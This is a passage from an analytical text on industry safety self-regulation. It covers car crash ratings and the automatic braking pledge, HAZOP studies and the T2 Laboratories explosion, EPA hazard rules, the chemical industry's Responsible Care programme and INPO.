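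The same company may also sell a less safe car in countries with weaker rules or less publicity about crash tests. In 2005 Toyota and Ford sold the new Yaris and Focus in Australia without even the option of stability control, Mathioudakis reports, although it was standard on both in many European countries. Within the EU, What Car? found that some models had it as standard in some countries but were not available with it in others, most often Ireland, Malta and Greece. In October 2016 Global NCAP, which promotes crash testing around the world, ran a crash test with its Latin American counterpart and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. They drove a Nissan Tsuru, then the company's cheapest saloon in Mexico, into a Nissan Versa, its cheapest in the United States. The Tsuru had no airbags, and its driver would probably have died,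 whereas the Versa's driver would probably have had only minor injuries. The Tsuru was a much older design, not another version of the Versa, but Nissan was still selling it in Mexico when it could no longer sell such a car in the United States.

### What crash ratings reward

Crash ratings give buyers information they could not get by looking at a car. Euro NCAP has published star ratings since 1997 and tests about 30 models a year. According to ETSC, the average car received two stars for occupant protection when testing began, and by 2008, 90% of the tested cars on sale had four or five. ETSC credits this improvement to both the ratings and EU rules, which became stricter over the decade. Going from four stars to five reduces the risk of fatal injury by an estimated 12%.

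Ratings can also encourage carmakers to add a particular device. From 2002, Euro NCAP gave up to three bonus points for seat belt reminders, which could decide whether a car got four stars or five. The share of new cars in the EU with a reminder for the driver rose from 56% in 2005 to 70% in 2008. That year, 97% of executive cars had one, but only 68% of superminis did.

Protection for pedestrians improved much more slowly. Euro NCAP rated it separately, and new cars sold in the EU in 2008 earned an average of 36% of the available points, compared with 88% for protecting occupants. Car buyers gain little from preventing injuries to pedestrians, because those injuries happen to other people. Swedish buyers demanded very safe cars for themselves, yet Sweden came second to last when ETSC ranked countries by the share of new cars with three stars for pedestrian protection. This was partly because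 Swedish buyers preferred larger cars.

In 2009, Euro NCAP combined its separate results into one overall rating and put more emphasis on pedestrian protection. A carmaker that wanted the top score then had to do more to protect people outside the car, even if buyers looked only at the number of stars.

### The 2016 braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect likely collisions ahead. It warns the driver and applies the brakes if the driver does not react in time. In 2016 IIHS and NHTSA persuaded 20 carmakers to commit publicly to fitting it to nearly all the vehicles they sold in the United States, though no law required them to do so.

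The pledge was unusually specific. Each company promised to put automatic braking in at least 95% of its vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds (about 3.9 tonnes) by the production year ending in August 2023. Vehicles with manual gearboxes had an extra year or more. By the 2025–26 production year, the 95% target extended to vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds, which added large pickups and vans. The pledge also defined what counted as automatic braking, so a company could not meet the target with a warning light.

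Carmakers reported their figures every year, Consumer Reports helped monitor them, and IIHS published the results by company. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) shows that half the companies had already passed 95% three years before the deadline. Five were below 50%: Fiat Chrysler, General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Mitsubishi. The table tracks those five, along with Kia and Porsche.

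| Company | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 0% | 75% | 99% |
| Fiat Chrysler, later Stellantis | 10% | 14% | 96% | 96% (carried over) |
| Mitsubishi | 5% | 39% | 99% | 100% |
| General Motors | 29% | 47% | 73% | 98% |
| Maserati | 69% | 48% | 71% | 96% |
| Porsche | 38% | 55% | 70% | 96% |
| Kia | 59% | 75% | 94% | 100% |

Each year ends in August. The later figures are from IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023), which confirmed that all 20 companies had met the first target.

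Progress was uneven because the pledge had no intermediate targets. Ford went from 6% in 2018 to 91% in 2020, while Maserati's share fell by 21 percentage points between 2019 and 2020. Jaguar Land Rover's zero in 2020 is misleading. According to Consumer Reports, all of its 2021 models had automatic braking as standard, but the company had not reported that the systems met the pledge's requirements.

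The figures also depended on the companies' honesty, because the companies reported their own percentages, certified that their systems performed well enough, and did not have to send updates once they reached the target.

Stellantis was the last company to fulfil the pledge, putting automatic braking in all of its heavier vehicles in the year to August 2026. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced on 2 December that the industry had met the whole pledge. IIHS had predicted that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, based on research which found that warning and braking systems together cut rear-end crashes by half. These figures are projections and do not measure the pledge's actual effect.

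### An easy test and a stricter rule

The pledge's main weakness is its low standard for braking. IIHS tested cars at 12 and 25 mph, and a system passed if it reduced the speed by 10 mph in either test or by 5 mph in both. A car travelling at 25 mph could therefore hit the obstacle at 15 mph and still count towards the 95%. The pledge did not require the system to detect pedestrians.

The federal rule is much stricter. NHTSA issued it in 2024, after Congress called for one in a 2021 law. It requires cars to avoid collisions with other vehicles at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Large carmakers had until September 2029 to comply.

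On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed to move that date to September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. In NHTSA's press release *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, administrator Jonathan Morrison explains that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests found that systems in 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency is also asking for evidence on unnecessary braking, which can cause crashes. The delay is still a proposal, despite the press release's title, and the public has 60 days to comment once it appears in the Federal Register.

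Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension unnecessary, since the 2024 rule already gave carmakers more than five years to comply and about 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The group also finds it odd that the government is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking too.

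A system that meets the pledge may be far from meeting the rule, so the 90% figure does not refute NHTSA's technical argument. But the test results can also support a case against postponing the rule. If carmakers met a low standard on time and then made slow progress towards a higher one, postponing the higher standard removes some of the pressure to improve.

Ratings have provided part of that pressure. IIHS introduced a pedestrian test in 2019 and later added a night-time version. In 2024 it replaced its original braking test with one at higher speeds that includes motorcycles and lorry trailers as targets. IIHS says many current systems perform much better than the pledge required. A rating body can raise its standard without renegotiating with 20 companies, though a carmaker content with a poor score can ignore the new standard.

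### Why the laggards caught up

The early adopters and the laggards probably had different reasons for fitting automatic braking. Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo had fitted it to more than 95% of their new cars by August 2019, and another six companies did so within the next year. Ratings are a more plausible explanation for this early adoption than the 2023 deadline. IIHS rated braking systems and made pedestrian detection part of its award criteria, and Consumer Reports gave extra points to cars that had such systems as standard. Buyers were also coming to expect automatic braking on any new car, so leaving it out could hurt sales.

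The laggards were slow to adopt automatic braking even though they faced the same ratings as other carmakers. In 2022, General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche each had it in 70–75% of their vehicles. All four reached 96–99% the next year, when the pledge fell due. Public criticism may also have helped. Consumer Reports singled out Fiat Chrysler in 2020 as far behind, and the company's share rose from 14% to 96% in two years, although it may already have been planning the change.

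The prospect of regulation probably mattered less for the timing. NHTSA published its proposal on 31 May 2023, when only three months of the deadline year remained, and proposed giving carmakers four years after the final rule to comply. But carmakers had known since the 2021 law that a rule was coming. A company saves less by delaying a system it expects to have to install anyway, so the law may have made the promise easier to keep.

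It also helped that the promise was easy to keep. The technology was already on sale, the test was undemanding, and each company knew its competitors had agreed to the same target. No comparable group of carmakers stayed out of the pledge, so nobody can say how much later the laggards would have acted without it.

The record on heavier vehicles suggests that the wording of the pledge influenced automakers. The pledge set no separate target for vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, so companies could offset a shortfall in these with their lighter vehicles. The heavier group consists of large pickups and vans, which are especially dangerous to other road users. In 2023 General Motors already met the 95% target across its whole range, although IIHS reports that only 6% of its heavier vehicles had automatic braking. Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had fitted it to all of theirs.

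## HAZOP, a hazard review method from one chemical company

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a series of meetings in which a small team goes through the design of a chemical plant and asks at each point what could go wrong and what would happen next. The study leaves only a document behind, so an inspector can't test it the way they can test automatic braking on a track. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then Britain's largest chemical company, developed the method in the 1960s, and by 1992 it was one of the methods that US law accepted for analysing hazardous plants. But the law did not cover every dangerous plant, and a company could satisfy it with a poor study.

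### How a study works

The team usually includes a leader who knows the method, people who designed the plant and people who will run it. They divide the drawings into small parts, such as one pipe or one vessel, and agree on what each part should do. Then they combine guide words with physical quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. The usual guide words are "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "part of" and "other than". When they combine "more" with "temperature", for instance, they ask how the vessel could get hotter than the designers intended.

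For each deviation that makes physical sense, the team looks for causes, works out the consequences and checks what protection the design already has. If the protection seems too weak, someone has to change the design or find out more.

Suppose operators slowly add a chemical to a reactor, where it reacts and gives off heat. Water flowing through a jacket around the reactor carries the heat away. Part of the study might look like this.

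| Deviation | Possible cause | What would follow | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No water flow | Supply valve fails closed | Mixture overheats and the vessel may burst | Add a second water supply and a low-flow alarm |
| Less water flow | Mineral scale in the pipes | Temperature creeps up, perhaps unnoticed | Clean the jacket regularly, add a temperature alarm |
| More water flow | Control valve sticks open | Reaction stalls and unreacted chemical builds up, then reacts all at once | Stop adding chemical if the temperature drops |
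| Reverse water flow | Pressure drops in the water main | Jacket empties back into the main | Fit a one-way valve |
| More pressure in the vessel | Blocked vent, or overheating | Vessel may burst | Fit a relief device large enough for the worst case |

Loss of cooling is dangerous because many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C of warming. If the mixture warms by 30 °C, it gives off heat about eight times as fast, which warms it further, a process engineers call a runaway reaction. The team would also ask whether a different reaction starts at the higher temperature and, if nobody knows, would request a laboratory test.

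The guide words make a team less likely to overlook a question, but the team still has to work out the answer. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) describes HAZOP as a qualitative technique that requires intuition and good judgement. A team that knows little about the chemistry can fill in every row of the table and still miss the main danger.

### From ICI to American law

The method began with the design of a phenol plant in the early 1960s. According to SCI, three people met three days a week for four months to study the design, which comes to about 150 days of staff time. ICI gradually refined the procedure and applied it to all its processes, but outsiders could not take a course in it until 1974.

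On 1 June that year an explosion at Nypro's chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Shortly afterwards the Institution of Chemical Engineers, a professional body, offered the first outside course, with tutors from ICI. The course filled up, which shows interest after the disaster but not how many companies went on to use the method. *ICI Leadership in Process Safety in Australia 1976 to 1996* credits ICI's response to Flixborough with making Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser in its petrochemicals division, a global leader in the field. Kletz also wrote the first book on HAZOP.

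ICI's staff published the method as well as teaching it. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP* lists a first paper by Lawley in 1974, a guide by Knowlton and Shipley of ICI in 1976, and another guide from the Chemical Industries Association, the British trade body, in 1977. The association based its guide on an ICI report, so competitors could follow a procedure that ICI had spent a decade improving. Each company still had to pay for its own meetings.

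The method changed as it spread. Lihou (1990), who led studies for clients in the chemical, offshore and water industries, reports that practice could be very different from what the early papers and the 1977 guide described. Some of this was sensible adaptation, but the variation meant that an outsider could infer less from the name "HAZOP" about what a company had done. In 2001 an international standard, IEC 61882, gave the name a common definition.

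Further accidents led to legal requirements. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and an explosion at a Phillips plant in Texas killed 23 in 1989. The industry had meanwhile started its own membership programme, Responsible Care. In 1990 Congress told OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, to write a rule on process safety, and the agency issued it in 1992.

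The rule requires companies to analyse the hazards of each process it covers and to update the analysis at least every five years. The team must include someone with experience of the process, and the company must respond promptly to its findings. HAZOP is one of six methods the rule names, alongside simpler ones such as checklists, but companies may use any of the six or an equivalent, so HAZOP itself is not compulsory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted almost identical requirements in 1996 for the strictest tier of its own rule, which protects people outside the plant.

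### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories employed 12 people in Jacksonville, Florida, and mainly made a petrol additive in a single second-hand reactor. Neither of its owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had worked with reactive chemical processes before. On 19 December 2007 an operator reported a cooling problem and asked the owners to return to the site. About ten minutes later the reactor burst, with the force of 1,400 pounds (about 640 kg) of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including the engineer, and injured 32, of whom 28 were members of the public at nearby businesses.

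The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that one of T2's design consultants had identified the need for a HAZOP before full-scale production. The CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) found no evidence that T2 ever did one. The CSB judged that a comprehensive HAZOP would probably have shown that T2 needed to test how the reaction behaved and whether its cooling and pressure relief were adequate.

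CSB's account of the accident supports that view. The reactor's cooling depended on a single water supply, which one stuck valve or blocked pipe could stop. The chemist had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor, none above 193 °C. CSB's tests found that a second, far more violent reaction began at about 199 °C. T2 had set the reactor's relief disc to open at about 28 bar, based on normal operation. A disc set to open at about 5 bar would probably have stopped the runaway before the second reaction started. A team asking about "no flow" and "more temperature" would have had reason to look into all of this.

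It is less certain that T2 would have done the study well. Three of its first ten batches had become unexpectedly hot, and the company adjusted the recipe and carried on. It later increased the batch size by a third without any recorded analysis of the new risks. A HAZOP run by the same people might have missed the second reaction too, unless they had brought in someone who knew more about runaway reactions.

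Although most of the injured were outsiders, the idea that companies neglect external harm doesn't explain T2's decision very well, because the engineer bore the worst of the harm himself. Minutes before the explosion, he told staff he thought there would be a fire, then went back into the control room. CSB concludes that T2 did not recognise the danger of a runaway reaction. In the threshold model, the owners' estimate of H, the expected harm, was far too low, so even a company that expected to bear all the harm could have decided against the study.

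This makes T2 a better example of the information account of diffusion than the carmakers were. But guidance on reactive chemicals was widely available, some of it free, and the consultant had told T2 what it needed to do. The owners' training may have made the warning easier to dismiss. A 2006 survey of 180 American chemical engineering departments found that only 11% required students to learn process safety. T2 was also short of money, which is why it had bought used equipment.

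### Why the rules missed T2

Neither hazard-analysis rule applied to the reaction that exploded. OSHA's rule covers listed toxic chemicals above set quantities and processes with at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of flammable liquids or gases. T2 had none of the listed chemicals, and OSHA tested the mixture from that reaction step and found that it did not meet the definition of a flammable liquid. EPA's rule has its own list, and T2 used nothing on it. The company did have to tell emergency planners which hazardous substances it stored, but its reports left out the additive, probably through a consultant's oversight.

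Regulators already knew about the gap. In 2002 CSB had published a study of 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals in the United States between 1980 and 2001. These accidents killed 108 people, and more than half involved chemicals that neither rule covered. CSB recommended extending both rules, but seven years later neither agency had fully done so. CSB's *Chemical Reaction, Hydrogen Release, Explosion, and Fire at AB Specialty Silicones* (2021), on a 2019 explosion in Illinois, again lists regulatory coverage of reactive hazards as a safety issue.

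Regulators like lists of hazardous chemicals because an inspector can compare them with what is in the storeroom. Such a list doesn't capture the danger at T2, which came from how the chemicals reacted with each other when hot. A small company that isn't covered by the list faces no penalty and often has no specialist to point out the hazards it has missed.

### Studies done for the file

Companies that carry out a hazard analysis may not learn much from it. An inspector can easily check that a report exists, is less than five years old and was signed by the right people, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone at the meetings asked how hot the mixture could get. A company that mainly wants to satisfy the inspector can save money by rushing the meetings or treating weak protections as adequate.

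Accident investigations suggest that the quality of these studies is a problem. In its report on an accident at a Kuraray America chemical plant, CSB (2022) lists the safeguards and recommendations in the plant's hazard analysis among the safety issues. CSB also lists the hazard analysis programme at AB Specialty Silicones as a safety issue in its report on that company. But CSB investigates plants where something has gone wrong, so its reports can't show how common poor studies are or how many accidents good ones have prevented.

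A company's actions after the meetings are better evidence of substantive adoption than the report itself. An outsider could check whether the company made the recommended changes and whether it repeated the analysis when it altered the process, for example by making larger batches, though this takes more work than checking a date.

### Rules on safer alternatives

Kletz also helped develop the idea of inherent safety. A HAZOP is a review of how a given design might fail, whereas inherent safety means choosing a design with less in it that can do harm, for instance by replacing a toxic chemical or storing less of it. In 2017 EPA introduced a requirement for companies to look for such alternatives. It repealed the requirement in 2019 and brought back a stronger version in 2024.

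The 2024 rule requires oil refineries and chemical manufacturers in EPA's strictest tier to analyse safer technologies as part of their hazard analysis. Some plants must also assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable. They must put at least one protective measure in place, such as a blast wall, which makes the rule harder to satisfy with a document alone. These extra requirements apply to plants within a mile of another covered refinery or chemical manufacturer, plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis, and refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic gas, to make petrol.

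On 24 February 2026 EPA proposed to drop all of these requirements for existing plants and to keep only the initial analysis, for newly built processes. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) calls the practicability assessment an "overly burdensome paperwork requirement" because assessing a measure without adopting it protects nobody. That is a fair criticism of the assessment, but the 2024 rule also requires these plants to adopt a measure, and EPA wants to repeal that requirement too.

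Its case against the duty to act is mainly about cost. EPA estimates that the measures would cost $169m a year, while accidents at the affected plants cost an average of $278m a year. The measures would therefore have to prevent about 60% of that damage to pay for themselves, or 75% if the cost of the analyses is included. EPA knows of no data suggesting they would prevent even half. But the accident figure leaves out some kinds of damage, so the true break-even point is lower.

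There is little evidence on whether such rules work. In 2019 EPA argued that states and localities with similar rules did not have lower accident rates. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey, which has such a programme, had too few accidents in the relevant industries to support any conclusion. The later view is more convincing, because a state with two or fewer accidents a year could halve its risk without the change being clear from its accident record.

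EPA would rather target poorly performing plants with inspections and enforcement. It points out that six of the 43 refineries with hydrogen fluoride units accounted for 89% of the group's accident costs from 2014 to 2023. A rule for all 43 looks wasteful if those six are the laggards, but one very large accident can dominate ten years of costs, so some of the other 37 may just have been lucky. Enforcement that follows an accident also can't protect the people already hurt in it.

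The two sides also disagree about whether plants are getting safer. EPA counts 147 reportable accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports a nearly 50% rise in recent years in releases that injured or killed people. These could both be true if most of the accidents in EPA's count hurt nobody. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, from Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the repeal, counts 113 deaths at regulated plants since 2004.

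The public comment period closed on 11 May 2026. In *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later that year, but Earthjustice still described the repeal as a proposal on 24 September. Unless EPA completes the repeal, plants must comply with the 2024 requirements by 10 May 2027. Replacing or modifying a hydrogen fluoride unit can cost between $50m and $900m, so a refinery that expects the repeal to go through has a strong reason to wait.

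## Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme for its own members

Responsible Care is a set of safety and pollution codes that the chemical industry's trade associations require their members to follow. It began in Canada, the American association adopted it in 1988–89, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had some version of it. Until 2005, American members did not have to let outsiders check whether they followed the codes. Researchers who compared members' plants with those of other companies found no sign that joining reduced pollution, but one study found that joining prevented many accidents.

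### Why competitors police each other

In the early 1980s the Canadian branch of Dow, a large chemical company, surveyed people at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had specific opinions about Dow, while people farther away judged it by the industry as a whole. According to *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004), Dow's president concluded that the company's good conduct at its own plants was practically irrelevant to its wider reputation.

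The Bhopal disaster of 1984 made the problem much worse. The plant belonged to the American company Union Carbide, but other chemical companies found that insurers and the public now regarded them as dangerous too. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) used share prices to measure how far the damage from one company's accident spread to others. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they calculated how far the shares of 735 companies with chemical operations moved from their expected value over the next five days.

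A company that had an average accident, with three or four people injured, lost about 1.4% of its market value, and an employee's death cost it another 2.6%. Other companies in the same line of business lost about 0.3% before Bhopal, and about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care. At the higher rate, a hypothetical company worth $5bn would have lost $55m because of another company's accident. After Bhopal, companies therefore had a financial reason to care about safety at their competitors' plants, which the threshold model omits because it includes only the harm a company's own plants might do.

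Few industries respond to this problem by writing rules for themselves. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash counts about seven environmental codes among the thousands of national trade associations in the United States. She points out that chemical companies mostly sell to other manufacturers, so the public hears about the risks of their products but rarely notices the benefits. The industry also has a few very large companies, which suffer most from its bad reputation and can afford to develop a code. Drug companies, whose products people can feel working, saw no need for a code.

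### Codes without penalties

In 1979 the Canadian association introduced a one-page statement of good intentions that members could choose to sign. Several refused, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. After Bhopal the association made signing a condition of membership, and it later added six codes with 152 elements, covering chemicals from research to disposal. From 1994 it had outsiders verify members' performance. It once asked a company to leave for not doing the public outreach the codes required.

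The American association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, was slower to introduce checks. It too made the programme a condition of membership, and it wrote six codes with more than 100 management practices covering areas such as emergency planning, process safety and pollution. The codes required activities but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

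Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Companies had no deadline at first, and only a consultant saw their individual scores. In 1996 the association's board told members to put every practice in place by the end of 1999. It also began giving the names of companies that had fallen behind to a board committee, which urged them to do more. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and send them the list. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association maintains that it has never expelled anyone.

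A trade association has good reasons to be gentle with its members. It depends on their fees, and a company that dislikes the rules can leave. If the association expels a company, it loses any influence over it, but that company's next accident will still hurt the rest of the industry. Antitrust law also limits how members can punish a company, as Lenox (2003) explains in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, because competitors may not band together to boycott it or raise its costs. The same law applies to newer associations of competitors, such as the AI developers' Frontier Model Forum.

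The codes required members to be open about their safety and environmental policies, and campaigners tested whether American members complied. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group phoned 192 members' plants with nine questions about these policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and only 17% of those answered all nine questions, or about one in ten of the plants phoned. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

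### Who joins, and who gains from it

Responsible Care does seem to have protected the industry's share prices. Barnett and King find that once it existed, an average accident had a negligible effect on the share prices of other companies. The improvement came from accidents at members' plants, which did less damage to the rest of the industry than before. Barnett and King think better information explains this, since members gave thousands of plant tours and coordinated their response to accidents. The time since the Bhopal disaster did not explain the change, even though memories of it were fading. Other developments in the 1990s might have contributed.

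Investors' calmer reaction to accidents does not show that plants became safer. Protecting share prices may even have weakened the programme, because a member that no longer loses $55m from a competitor's accident has less reason to press that competitor to improve.

Companies outside the association gained as much of this protection as members did, without contributing to it. This is known as free riding. A member can also free ride by joining and then not doing the work.

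A programme with no entry test may also attract poor performers. They have the most to gain from the protection of membership, since after an accident a member can argue that it was following the industry's accepted practice. Economists call this adverse selection. King and Lenox looked for it by comparing companies that were members in 1990 with the rest of the industry. Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to be members, as were companies in dirtier branches of the industry.

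Companies may have joined for reasons other than cover. Large and well-known companies joined more often, presumably because they had more reputation to lose, and dirty companies may have joined to learn from cleaner ones. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

Adverse selection makes it hard to judge what the programme achieved. Suppose, with invented figures, that members cut their emissions by 3% a year and non-members by 5%. If the members were companies with old equipment that would have managed only 1% on their own, the programme tripled their rate of improvement, even though they still improved more slowly than non-members. Researchers therefore have to estimate what members would have done if they hadn't joined.

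### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions reports required by US law. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they expected for its size and products.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. Because members may have differed from non-members in other ways, King and Lenox also ran an analysis that controlled for lasting differences between companies. The effect was no longer statistically significant in that analysis, which relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed it.

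Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at their old pace. One interpretation King and Lenox offer is that the programme did most to improve non-members, by turning critics' attention to them.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, had a better way of separating selection from effect. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, and looked for instrumental variables, which are factors that made a company more likely to join but had no other influence on pollution at a given plant. In one of their examples, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make membership more attractive to Dow as a whole, but would not directly make Dow clean up a plant in Louisiana. If Louisiana plants whose owners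 joined for such reasons pollute more than similar plants elsewhere, membership is a more likely cause than the kind of company that joins.

A study of Responsible Care found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of progress. A company that feels protected by its membership may put less effort into cutting emissions, which economists call moral hazard.

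The method assumes that one plant's circumstances have no direct effect on another. If Dow developed cleaner equipment for New Jersey and then installed it in Louisiana, membership would look better than it was, so this cannot explain the result. Membership would look worse than it was if Dow moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana. The size of the estimate is also uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. It found no reduction on average, and only some of its calculations showed an increase in air pollution, of 7–9%. Neither version supports the claim that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

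### Accidents at members' plants

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. They examined 2,963 plants over the same years and counted 304 workplace accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, but a simple comparison is misleading because members also tended to be larger and dirtier companies.

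They again looked for something that would push a company to join without affecting its accidents, and chose the share of its toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. The law already required companies to control these pollutants, so a company that emitted mainly these could follow the programme's pollution code at little extra cost and join for the publicity. The control equipment burns or absorbs the pollutants just before they leave the plant, so it should do little to prevent an explosion or a fall.

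| Serious accidents per 100 plants per year | |
|---|---|
| Non-members, actual | 1.12 |
| Members, actual | 1.59 |
| Members, estimated by the model | 1.32 |
| Members, estimated by the model as if they had not joined | 4.31 |

The difference between the last two figures is 2.99 accidents per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. But this implies that without Responsible Care, members would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members did, which is a lot to attribute to a programme with so few checks. The result is also statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents alone was not significant.

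A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants of non-members, gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or roughly 30%. Matching can allow only for differences that appear in the data, so this estimate isn't conclusive either. Responsible Care probably prevented accidents in its early years, but the true reduction could be much smaller than 69%.

The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme helped mainly the companies that joined early, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

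### Why accidents fell and pollution didn't

A company bears more of the harm from an accident than from its routine emissions. An explosion destroys its equipment, injures its workers and raises its insurance bill, and Barnett and King's figures show that its stock price also falls. Emissions mostly affect people outside the plant, who may never know which company harmed them. In the threshold model, s, the share of the harm that falls on the company, is therefore high for accidents and low for pollution. A programme that mainly reminds managers of a danger can work when the company already gains from preventing it.

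Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give a similar explanation and add that accidents are cheaper to prevent than pollution. Safety can improve when senior managers emphasize it, because workers want to avoid getting hurt and will pass the message down through the plant. Reducing pollution often takes new equipment or a redesigned process. Accidents therefore have both a higher s and a lower c, the cost of using the method, and we cannot tell from the two studies which difference matters more.

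The accident study is also a poor measure of the neighbours' safety, because it counts only accidents that killed workers or put them in hospital. An accident that injured only people outside the plant would not appear in it. Emissions are the better measure of harm outside the plant, and members did no better than other companies on emissions.

### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the American association decided to require every member to be certified by outside auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round. Auditors visit each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. Critics had asked for outside checks for years, so the change was a useful test of whether the lack of such checks was the programme's main weakness.

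Two later studies compared changes at members' plants after 2005 with changes at other chemical plants over the same period. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

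In 2014 Li and colleagues thought that certification might reduce pollution, where the programme had been failing, even if it did not further reduce accidents. They relied partly on a 2013 draft of the emissions study, which reported that members' emissions fell after certification, but that result is not in the published version.

The results may have been disappointing partly because auditors check that a company has a system for setting environmental and safety goals and reviewing its progress, but do not require any particular level of emissions. A certificate, like a HAZOP report, is easier to verify than a change in how the plant runs. Certification also had less to add as regulation grew. The 2013 draft cites an estimate that government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002.

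Certification continues. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member plants undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, so we can't tell whether the programme contributed to the reduction.

### A stricter club for nuclear plants

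The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the usual example of effective self-regulation by an industry. American nuclear companies founded it on the recommendation of a presidential panel after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. INPO's first chairman said that each company had become "a hostage of each other licensee", because an accident at any plant would affect them all. The chemical industry had the same problem after Bhopal, but INPO has stronger ways to deal with a careless member than Responsible Care does.

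INPO evaluates its members' plants and head offices, accredits their training and analyses what goes wrong. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), an article in the insurance trade publication *Claims Journal*, describes peer criticism as central to INPO's work. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO's board at the time consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies. A chief executive whose plant does badly therefore has to face others who could suffer from its next accident, and has the authority to fix the problem.

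Insurers add to the pressure. The blogger Devanney, a critic of INPO, writes that a nuclear plant can hardly get insurance without belonging to it. If so, nuclear operators cannot resign as easily as chemical companies could.

The NRC can also shut a plant down. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Every member knows that INPO can do so again. The chemical association had no such arrangement with a regulator.

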